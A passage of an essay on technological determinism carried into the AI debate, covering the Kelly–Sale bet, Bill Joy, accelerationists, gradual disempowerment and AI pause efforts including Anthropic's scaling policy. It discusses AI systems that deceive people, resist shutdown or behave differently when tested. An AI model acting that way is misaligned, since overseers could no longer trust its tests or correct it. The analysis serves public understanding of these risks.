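In 1995 Kelly interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale for *Wired*. Sale, a writer who admired the Luddites, had gained some notoriety by smashing computers with a sledgehammer. He predicted that industrial civilisation would collapse within 25 years, and Kelly asked whether he would bet on it. As Kelly (2021) recounts in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, they agreed on $1,000, and Bill Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the cheques. At the time, Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* cited their debate as a particularly disturbing example of how people talked about technology, with one side saying that it "sucks" and the other that it is "groovy".

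Sale named three disasters that would come together by 2020:

- The economy would collapse, and the dollar, the yen and the German mark would be worthless.
- The poor would rebel against the rich, both within countries and between them.
- Environmental catastrophes would make whole regions unlivable, such as Australia because of the hole in the ozone layer and most of Africa because of new diseases.

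Kelly bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to such a convergence. He later said "close" was a poor word for a bet because it is completely arbitrary.

Patrick gave his decision on 31 December 2020, judging each of the three predicted disasters separately. He sided with Sale on the environment because he thought fires, floods, melting ice and record heat had brought the world at least close to disaster. Kelly easily won on the economy, with American share prices at a record. The mark had disappeared, but only because Germany had replaced it with the euro. Patrick called the war between rich and poor a toss-up, with an edge to Sale. But he held that "convergence" required all three disasters, so he ruled that Kelly had won, though it was "a squeaker, and not much cause for celebration".

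The ruling is reasonable, but another judge could have given more weight to Kelly's claim that the world would be nowhere near the triple disaster, since Patrick thought that one part of it was at hand and another in doubt. Sale refused to accept the result. Rad Geek (2021), in *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad*, quotes him as saying that the world was much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's, along with Kelly's retort, which gave the post its title.

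In his own defence, Kelly conceded that Sale was half right about the environment, but added that it was a strange disaster if the billions of people living through it had hardly noticed and were not behaving as if civilisation had collapsed. Their behaviour is good evidence on the question the two men bet on, because people would notice if their currency became worthless, but it does little to settle the disagreement between Kelly and Ellul. Ellul expected people to be comfortable in the technological society and thought their comfort was part of the problem. Sale forecast that alcohol, television and drugs would stop placating the poor, whereas Ellul would have expected television to keep doing so.

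So the bet tested whether industrial civilisation is stable, and neither Ellul nor Winner had predicted its collapse by a certain date. Ellul named a general war as one of the few things that might end the technological society, so for him a collapse would have been a kind of escape. Winner wrote that if no one ever made another technological breakthrough, people would still face "a host of problems" about the meaning of technology in their lives. Sale lost his $1,000, but neither outcome would have shown whether Ellul or Winner was right.

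Kelly explained his victory by saying that Sale had misjudged people's capacity to deal with problems, and the case of the ozone layer supports him. Australia stayed livable partly because governments kept to the Montreal Protocol. But their response included a lasting international ban, and Kelly gives such bans little credit in his theory.

Kelly then offered Sale a second bet, double or nothing, on the next 25 years. He predicted that by 2045 poverty and war between nations would be rare and most energy would be renewable. Sale declined. Fourteen months later Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which counts against the forecast about war, though the period has nearly two decades left.

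A bet closer to the real dispute would be hard to arrange. Ellul and Kelly would both bet that societies cannot permanently refuse a technology that many people want, and only Winner might bet that they can. Another bet could be based on a list of ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, seeing a doctor or parking a car, with a check every ten years of how many people can do with a smartphone and how many they can do without one. Kelly could safely bet that people with a phone would be able to do more each time, and Winner that people without one would be able to do less, but both might be right.

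## The dispute carried over to advanced AI, 2000–2026

Ellul, Winner and Kelly argued mainly about technologies that people operate, such as looms, power grids and telephones. Artificial intelligence (AI) renews their question about the technological order and adds one about machines that can pursue goals. Bill Joy raised both questions in April 2000 in *Wired*, which Kelly had edited until the previous year.

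### Bill Joy's call to give up research

Joy had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, so his fear of machines hardly came from ignorance. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 with Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, in which one passage troubled him most. Its writer thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they had to accept whatever the machines decided, without people choosing to hand over power or the machines seizing it. People would let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions were better. Eventually nobody would understand the decisions that kept society running, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

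Joy then discovered that Kaczynski had written the passage. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the attacks murderous, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. It resembles Winner's 1977 account of people who drift into relying on a technology and must then supply whatever it needs.

Joy himself worried about technologies that can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a single engineered germ, robot or microscopic machine could become many. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, whereas he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which small groups could obtain. The danger could arise without anyone planning it, through a series of small, sensible steps. He thought it quite likely that engineers would learn within twenty years to build self-copying machines molecule by molecule, but they did not. His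 date for an intelligent robot, about 2030, has not yet come.

Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do so. Officials had reasoned that such weapons would be hard to invent but easy to copy, so the country would be safer without them.

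The United States did give up germ weapons, but its example does not transfer easily to AI. It already had nuclear weapons, and cheap germ weapons would mainly have helped its weaker rivals. A country or company that leads in AI expects to gain by developing it further. Joy also did not mention that the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty that followed.

Joy himself saw that enforcement would also be difficult. Governments could watch for nuclear tests, but companies would develop the new technologies for ordinary customers, and inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work in thousands of places. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their secrets because of the inspections. He also wanted scientists to take something like a doctor's oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

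Joy's best historical example is the scientists who built the atomic bomb. They began because they feared that Hitler would build one first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this to momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. He noted that in 2000 no war was forcing anyone to hurry, and said people were driven instead by habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know.

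Joy's critics mostly attacked the idea of forbidding knowledge. *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), in MIT Technology Review, called it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. But that uncertainty also means nobody can promise that the research will turn out well. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More, who later proposed the proactionary principle, placed Joy in a long line of theocrats and autocrats. The comparison is unfair because Joy wanted a voluntary agreement, though the inspections he described would have required a great deal of official power.

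### Kelly's doubts about superhuman AI

One might expect Kelly to call superhuman AI inevitable, since he said this of so much else. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay subtitled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, did the opposite. He compared people who await such a machine to the islanders of Micronesia who prayed for aircraft to return with more goods. He made five objections:

- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.
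- No mind is general-purpose, because anything designed to do everything does each thing less well than a specialist.
- A machine made of silicon will not think as people do, and one made of living tissue would cost more than a baby.
- Intelligence cannot grow without limit, and there was no sign that it was doubling at regular intervals.
- Thinking alone does not solve problems. Cells grow at their own speed, so a biologist has to wait for the experiment however clever she is.

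The point about dimensions is correct but limited. Suppose one mind scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in persuasion, and another scores 5 and 7. Nobody can rank them without deciding how much each skill matters. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related argument against ranking all minds on one line, and adds that a high score on one sort of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't guarantee ability elsewhere. But a machine that scored 10 in both skills would rank above both minds on any weighting. A machine could also be dangerous without being better at everything. It could be worse than a squirrel at remembering where acorns are buried and still be dangerous if it was better than people at science, planning and persuasion.

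Kelly's argument for a limit on intelligence has a similar gap. He asks why human beings could not already be at the maximum. They could, but nothing suggests that evolution stopped exactly there, and a limit far above the human level would be little comfort. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called it almost certain that machines would surpass people eventually, and quite possibly within a lifetime.

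Kelly's claim about general-purpose minds has held up worst. In August 2026 he wrote on his blog, The Technium, that language models, the programs behind chatbots, have "a PhD level of knowledge in literally every subject". He added that they still flail when controlling a robot's body, so he was right that their abilities would be uneven. His remark about experiments has held up best, because thinking faster doesn't make cells divide faster.

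Kelly acknowledged in 2017 that the chance of a superhuman AI was greater than zero, and he supported work on making AI friendly. He thought the risk should influence policy about as much as the risk of an asteroid strike. The comparison fails because people are spending billions of dollars to develop more powerful AI, whereas asteroid strikes are natural events.

### A billion AIs or four

By 2026 Kelly was writing more about who would control AI than about how clever it might become. Only a few organisations could afford to train the best models, and he disliked the idea of three or four AIs running the world. He expected the cost to fall until everyone could own an AI. In his account, better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability about every eight months, and if chips also keep improving, the cost halves every six or seven months.

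If the cost halved every six months, it would fall by a factor of about a million (2²⁰) in ten years, and a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100. If the cost halved only once a year, the same run would still cost almost $100,000, so the forecast depends heavily on the present rate lasting.

Kelly acknowledges that the owner would have a ten-year-old model, but thinks it would be good enough for 99 per cent of most jobs. It would be enough for writing letters, though it might not be enough for arguing with a bank that had the newest model, because in a contest the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable either one is. Cheap AI could therefore make everybody more capable without making power more equal.

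Kelly's plan also increases the danger that Joy described. The owner of a personal AI could use it without asking permission and train it without following anyone else's guidelines. Kelly finds this liberating, but Joy saw powerful knowledge in the hands of any individual as the main threat.

In "Swarm Intelligence", a post of October 2026, Kelly imagined the world in fifty years. Countless small AIs, some barely smarter than insects, negotiate in the background, and people notice them only when they fail. No company or government controls the whole swarm. When it causes harm, there may be no single owner to blame, which Kelly calls both a blessing and a curse. He would tend the swarm like a garden, using fences, permissions and isolation, and govern it "indirectly, imperfectly, with observation and constant intervention".

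This is the claim that nobody controls technology, made as a fairly cheerful forecast. Winner had worried that large systems would leave people with nobody to hold responsible, and Kelly agrees that the problem is unsolved, saying there is no practical way to assign blame for harm that arises between AIs. Gardeners control most of what grows in a garden, but people have had much less success controlling rabbits in Australia, so the gardener comparison helps only if AIs can be contained.

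The futurist John Smart, who cites Kelly's *Out of Control*, is more confident that no small group will keep control. He claims that about 95 per cent of any healthy complex system is locally controlled, and that by 2036 no oligopoly will be able to keep up with the AI network. But if "healthy" means not centrally controlled, the 95 per cent rule is true by definition, and a few firms could still run an unhealthy system.

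Kelly sounds least sure of himself in *Without a theory of intelligence*, from August 2026. He thinks AI developers are like the engineers who built wasteful steam engines for decades before anyone had a theory of heat. The developers try whatever they can think of to make a system behave, and cannot predict what it will do. He hopes a theory of intelligence would show them how to give a machine values as well as rules, and so provide "something to steer by". This fits poorly with his older advice to adopt technologies early and correct them in use, which is itself trial and error.

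### The accelerationists

Other optimists wanted technology to develop faster. On 16 October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the web browser company Netscape, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Roberts (2023), an editor at *Fortune*, thought it more notable for style than for substance. Andreessen described markets and technology together as a "techno-capital machine" that produces endless growth and works for human beings. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and called this a form of murder. Among the enemies he listed were the precautionary principle and "trust and safety", companies' name for the staff who police abuse on their services. He included Kelly in his list of patron saints.

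The effective accelerationists (e/acc) had formed on Twitter the year before. Their best-known member posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and civilisation are such forms, and that people should help the process along. Kelly had also traced a progression from stars through sunflowers to computer chips. The e/acc version makes the weak step in the argument easier to see. Even if the universe did favour whatever uses the most energy, it would not follow that people should help it, just as a forest fire's rapid use of energy is no reason to start one.

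Andreessen called his view a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed with good reason, since the manifesto lists enemies, and naming enemies is political. The list also implies that regulators and critics can slow technology down, or Andreessen would not have needed to oppose them. Accelerationists therefore cannot hold the strictest form of determinism. They believe people can influence the pace of technology, and they want it to be fast.

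### The stream and the valley

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, came closer to the strict form. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. They conclude that AI which replaces human workers is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave that to others.

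Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. Their evidence also includes the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, money, monumental buildings and tax officials after more than 10,000 years apart. The computing power for a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 became available in about 2020, by their estimate, and the company trained GPT-4 only two years later.

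Kelly had drawn the same conclusion in 2010, when he wrote that replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. The objection from Price's apples applies to both versions, since a list of discoveries made by several people cannot show how many discoveries everyone missed. The Aztec comparison has the same defect. The Incas governed a vast empire with knotted strings instead of writing, and no native American society smelted iron.

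Whittle's jet engine is good evidence against a fixed timetable for inventions. He patented it in 1930, but the British Air Ministry was not interested, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee. The engine could have been built several years earlier if an official had paid for it.

Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that an invention was inevitable when many people are trying independently. Suppose six laboratories each have an even chance of building some new kind of AI. The chance that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or less than 2 per cent. This assumes that what stops one laboratory does not stop the others. If all six obey a common rule that cuts each one's chance to 5 per cent, the chance that all fail rises to 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If the rule binds only four of them, the other two still have even chances, and the chance that all fail is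 about 20 per cent. Past inventors who arrived at the same invention had no such rule, so their record is not evidence of what one would do.

Even if an invention were certain, that would not settle which form of it people use. Barnett and colleagues therefore need a further argument, and they use the example of cleaning rooms. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean, but someone must still be in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Robots will replace the cleaners once they cost less. The argument about cost is sound, but law and custom also decide where people work. Autopilots can fly an airliner for most of a journey, yet regulators still require two pilots. Airlines can afford to pay both because their competitors have to do the same.

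The essay answers counterexamples better than most defences of determinism do. It argues that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas could replace it, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. It considers the real test to be a technology whose advantages are quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable, such as nuclear weapons. It also notes that British bans on exporting machinery failed to stop smugglers, and that American attempts to restrict encryption collapsed within five years. This is Dafoe's mechanism of selection by rivalry, and the essay is right that it is strongest in these cases.

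But nuclear weapons do not support them as well as they think. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it now, though many more could build it, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Governments failed to prevent the weapon but have largely limited its spread. The comparison with encryption is also limited, because anyone can copy a program, while training the most advanced AI requires enormous numbers of chips that very few companies can make.

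Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher in Prague, objects that the essay treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He thinks people may learn to act together on a larger scale, and that a civilisation that did so could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. He presents this growth in coordination as a trend. Evidence against the trend is easy to find, but as long as such growth is possible, past failures to coordinate don't show that the future is fixed.

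In *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Drago defends differential technology development, which means speeding up safer technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones or displace them. He wants an AI equivalent of renewable energy. Solar power supports his case in that German subsidies brought down its price early. But solar panels began to replace coal on a large scale only when they were cheaper, and AI that assists workers would likewise have to compete with AI that needs no workers.

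Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation is desirable, chiefly because it could bring medical cures to billions of people now alive. If so, delay would do great harm. But this argument for speed matters only if people can choose the speed. The last line invites software engineers to apply for a job accelerating the inevitable. Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

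### Selection among machines

Some writers accept most of the premise about competition but fear where it leads. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. These conditions do not require genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies make more copies of those that perform well.

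Hendrycks expects companies and armies under pressure to give more work to AI systems, and more freedom to those that get results without waiting for approval. A system that deceives people when this is useful, or resists being shut down, may last longer than one that does not. Selection therefore favours what he calls selfish behaviour, in the biologist's sense of behaviour that spreads a trait at others' expense, even if no programmer intends it. Animals often cooperate with relatives or with partners who can return a favour, but Hendrycks doubts that this would protect people, who would not be the machines' relatives and might soon have little to offer them.

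Competition among AI agents selects for whatever buyers, courts and inspectors reward. Suppose one agent in a hundred cuts corners, and such agents multiply 1.2 times as fast as honest ones in each generation. They will be the majority after 26 generations. But if inspectors catch and remove a fifth of the corner-cutters each generation, those agents multiply only 0.96 times as fast as honest ones (1.2 × 0.8) and slowly die out.

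Hendrycks accepts this, and recommends carefully designing the systems' motives, limiting what the systems can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. The argument therefore shows only what happens if nobody inspects, but inspectors who face clever and deceptive machines may catch far fewer than a fifth.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and five co-authors, among them Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They describe how people could lose control without any machine rebelling. They start by arguing that the economy, the state and culture serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these systems have needed people to run them. A government that starves its population, for example, loses its soldiers, clerks and taxpayers.

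AI could weaken this dependence in each system:

- In the economy, firms replace workers with cheaper AI. People then have less to spend, and companies pay less attention to what they want.
- In the state, officials collect more tax from companies that use AI and less from wages. They can also run ministries, police forces and armies with fewer people, so a strike or a refusal to obey has less effect. The authors compare this with countries that live on oil and can afford to ignore their citizens.
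- In culture, AI systems write more of what people read and become their companions. Ideas then spread because they suit these systems, whether or not they do people any good.

The systems also influence one another, so citizens cannot easily use one to repair the rest. Rich companies can lobby the state against rules on automation, and AI-made media can persuade voters that the rules are unnecessary. Any firm or ministry that held back would fall behind. The authors think the result could be permanent, because by the time most people objected they would no longer have the means to change it.

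Intentionally or not, the paper repeats much of Winner's account. In both, nobody plans the outcome, which comes from many separate and reasonable decisions. Large systems influence the authorities that supervise them, and people notice only when it is too late to ask for anything but compensation. Winner's question "What governs?" fits the paper's subject too.

The systems Winner described still needed staff, and so did Ellul's automated factory. Its workers had lost their say over its purpose but could still stop it. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, AI would take away this last power, which neither Ellul nor Winner expected people to lose.

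Retired people are the best evidence against the argument. They do not work or fight, yet in most democracies politicians court them and hesitate to cut their pensions. Voting rights can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that a whole population of dependants would have no such allies. There is no historical case of that kind to examine. Loyal AI advisers could also represent people, but they would help most if they were about as good as the advisers to the companies and ministries on the other side.

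### Ellul's technique in an age of AI

Ellul's claims about technique suit AI better in some respects than the machines of his own time. A firm that lets software choose its suppliers, job candidates and prices is acting literally on his remark that a machine could choose between methods as well as a person. Developers also compare their systems by scores on standard tests, but someone still chooses what the tests reward. The old objection to Ellul, that people make such choices, therefore applies, but it depends on someone remembering that there was a choice. Such a person is harder to find if an AI system also proposes the tests.

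Self-augmentation also becomes nearly literal when AI systems write much of the code for their successors.

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth draws on Ellul in *Against the Machine* (2025). He calls the system of technology, money and state power the Machine and regards AI as its latest stage. Like Ellul, he treats resistance as partly a spiritual matter. He recommends that people set personal limits, such as refusing a smartphone, and respects those who withdraw further. Ellul had declined to offer such practical advice. But personal refusal does not protect people from the effects of technology that everyone else adopts, as the herders of Sevettijärvi discovered. Someone who will not use AI may still have to apply for a job at a company that uses it to read applications.

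On one point Ellul looks out of date. He could safely leave thinking machines out of his theory, and his followers cannot.

### A normal technology, or a bus without brakes

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that decides its own future. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes, but over decades and under human control.

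Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often call progress in AI: better methods, useful products built with them, and people changing how they work in order to use the products. The third takes longest. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine. They expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising AI, and they would rather make society resilient than restrict who may build the systems.

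Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are also impatient with grand predictions. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they complain that some writers treat human-level AI as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", Andreessen's phrase, and imagine it dissolving institutions that those writers describe only crudely. By October 2026 the argument over "normal technology" was popular enough that people had made AI-generated musicals defending each side, as Kelly noted in a post relayed by RSS Parrot's *The Technium*.

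The electrical comparison is good evidence that hospitals and government offices will change slowly. It applies less well to the companies that build AI, because their programmers can start using a new model the day it is ready and have good reason to. Slow adoption does not guarantee control either, because drift can be gradual. Americans took decades to adopt the car and still got towns that many of them had not wanted.

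In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepted half of the premise that technology is autonomous. He wrote that forces too powerful to stop were driving progress in AI, but that people could change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and how they introduce the technology: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He wanted researchers to learn to read what happens inside AI models before the models became too powerful. He also favoured limits on chip exports to China, partly because a country with a secure lead could use some of it to work on safety.

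So Amodei thinks people can't control whether advanced AI arrives, but can partly control its form and timing. This is close to Kelly's division between inevitable stages and chosen forms, except that Amodei was running one of the companies developing the technology. His prediction that nobody can stop its arrival was therefore partly a statement about what he and his competitors would do. By September 2026 some in the industry thought companies could agree on the speed, and Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

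### When the machine can pursue goals

In 2010 Kelly listed control over one's own goals as a sign of autonomy, but he had no example of it. An AI agent comes closer than his drone did. A person gives it a task, and it sets its own intermediate goals, some of which the person may never have considered or wanted. Kelly's phrase "what technology wants" can then apply fairly literally to a single machine. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the attempt to make such a system pursue what its makers or users intend.

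Suppose engineers learn to make AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. Job seekers then use AI to write and send five hundred applications a month instead of ten, and employers use it to reject most of them unread. Soon nobody gets an interview without an AI, and honest applicants are no easier to find. The result is a traffic jam of the kind Winner described, even though every system has done what its owner asked. Aligned systems could help people negotiate a way out, such as a shared limit on applications, but someone would have to want the agreement and have the authority to enforce it. Kulveit and his co-authors are worried about exactly this kind of world.

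Suppose instead that governments control the order well. They license a single laboratory, make it work slowly, and let a parliament vote on every new model. The laboratory may still build a system whose goals differ from the ones it tried to instil, because voting on a model does not give engineers a way to instil them. With more time, the engineers could run more tests, but this would help only if the tests showed what the system would do outside the laboratory.

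Earlier technologies seldom behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, because the company's engineers had written software that recognised an official emissions test and made the cars run cleaner during it. When investigators exposed this in 2015, they could blame the people who had written the code. An AI system may learn to recognise a test without being programmed to, an ability researchers call situational awareness. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that he finds this ability frightening because it is a symptom of something complicated inside the system that people can neither fully explain nor predict. He does not think his argument depends on whether the system is conscious.

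This undermines both Winner's and Kelly's remedies. Winner wanted people to take a technology away for a while and see what they learned, which assumes that the technology stays where they put it. Kelly's method of constant testing assumes that a device behaves the same in testing as in use. Both assumptions hold for a motorway but might fail for a capable agent with aims of its own.

The two problems also make each other worse. A developer who finds that a system behaves well only under test ought to stop and repair it, which could take months. If rivals are likely to release something similar in the meantime, the developer has a reason to persuade itself that the fault is minor.

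## Efforts to pace AI development, 2022–2026, and what they show about steering

From late 2022, people inside and outside the AI companies tried to slow AI development, and their attempts allow a rough test of the three accounts. If Ellul was right when he wrote in 1954, restraint gives way to efficiency, so a developer who holds back soon starts again or loses to one who never stopped. If Winner was right, developers adjust their rules and goals to the systems they already have, a process he called reverse adaptation. If Kelly was right, bans eventually fail, but people can change a technology's form and timing.

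Ellul's prediction is the easiest of these to refute, because a single company that gave up something valuable and kept to its decision would count against it. Kelly's is harder to refute, because almost any delay is consistent with it. No government banned advanced AI in these years, so the record can't show how long such a ban would last. Testing Winner's prediction requires a rule written before the systems it was meant for existed, and one AI company published such a rule in 2023.

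### Technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts observed that people who feared AI might kill everyone rarely discussed building it more slowly. By slowing, she meant cutting the general speed of progress, moving effort from dangerous work to safer work, or halting one kind of work until researchers were confident it was safe. She thought many people dismissed all of these options because they saw technology as a path the world had to follow.

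She countered that people had held back many valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, though they never explicitly coordinated on this and any one of them might gain by pursuing it. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

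Even technologies that nobody opposed often came late. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was then killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

Her cases contradict Ellul's claim that no power on earth could withstand technique, but they are less useful for thinking about AI. The founders of Mechanize had a fair answer to lists like hers, since better AI brings quick gains that are hard to get any other way. Penicillin was delayed more by neglect than by restraint, and it was eventually developed.

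The closest precedent on the list is genetic engineering. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and worked out safety rules under which the research continued. The pause lasted less than a year and changed how the biologists worked more than what they eventually made, which is what Kelly would expect. But there were few laboratories, governments paid for most of them, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

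Grace also argued that an AI likely to destroy the world would be worthless to its owner, so nobody would have a profit motive to build it. This holds only if the owner knows the AI is that dangerous. AI developers have earned money from each model so far, and they disagree about which future one would be too dangerous. Her other general point holds up better. She suspected that people treat any force, however weak, as unlimited, and so dismiss a delay of a few years because nobody can stall AI for ever. Ellul often reasoned this way, and it is a mistake whatever one thinks of AI.

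### Six months in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers. The institute's website counts 31,810 signatures. Nine days after publishing the letter, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or to withdraw products already on sale.

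No major developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Ellul would not have been surprised, though strictly speaking nobody abandoned a pause, because nobody had begun one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, later offered a different explanation: slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He wrote that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a sustained way. He compared studying them to learn how to align stronger models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

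Amodei has a point about laboratory research, but governments and companies could have used six months for other things. A verifiable pause requires inspectors who can see what a company is training, and the industry had none in 2023. Anthropic began working with evaluators inside the company only in the autumn of 2026. Amodei also ran a company competing to overtake GPT-4, so the argument served his interests.

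The letter raised a practical problem that came up again in 2026. Outsiders who don't know a company's training schedule can't tell whether a pause disrupts its plans or falls between two training runs and changes little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI could have granted much of the letter's request without changing its plans.

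In October 2025 the same charity went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. The signatures show support for a prohibition, but not what would happen to the first company to comply, which is the question Ellul's work raises.

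### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If tests showed that a model had passed a certain level of ability, such as being able to give real help in making biological weapons, the company had to put stricter safeguards in place before going further, and to pause if it could not build them in time.

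On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the hardest requirements into the second group. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research.

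This is Dafoe's mechanism of selection among rivals, written into corporate policy. It supports Ellul less clearly than it first appears to, because Anthropic was responding to rivalry it expected. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It had never paused, so no reckless competitor had overtaken it during a pause.

For Winner, the important question is why the rule changed. Changing a rule is sensible when people learn that a danger is smaller than they thought. If they have learned only that compliance is burdensome, they are fitting the rule to the system. Anthropic (2026) gave reasons of both kinds in its post announcing the new version. It said that its tests could no longer settle whether some models had crossed a threshold, so it had been unable to persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. It also said that the political climate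 had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Experts at the research organisation RAND had judged the highest standard of security "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies.

Uncertainty about testing is a reason to rewrite a threshold, but hardly a reason to relax the requirements that apply once it is crossed. The remaining reasons for relaxing them concern cost. This case fits Winner's prediction better than any other in the record.

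In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund take a kinder view of the change. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause. The promise to do so also gave it a motive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be ruinously expensive. They began with a poor opinion of the change but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise nobody would follow.

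They also list the freedom the company gained. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, higher threshold for AI research, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must pursue a list of safety goals that it calls public but non-binding. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports, which Williams and Freund value, although it largely assesses its own work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

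Yet Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a critic of the company. If his account is accurate, Anthropic began the delay that set it back the most in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. It could apparently delay because it was ahead. Ellul's theory does not allow for a leader that gives up part of its lead out of caution, but a theory of rivalry does, since a competitor in front can slow down without falling behind.

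### The summer of 2026

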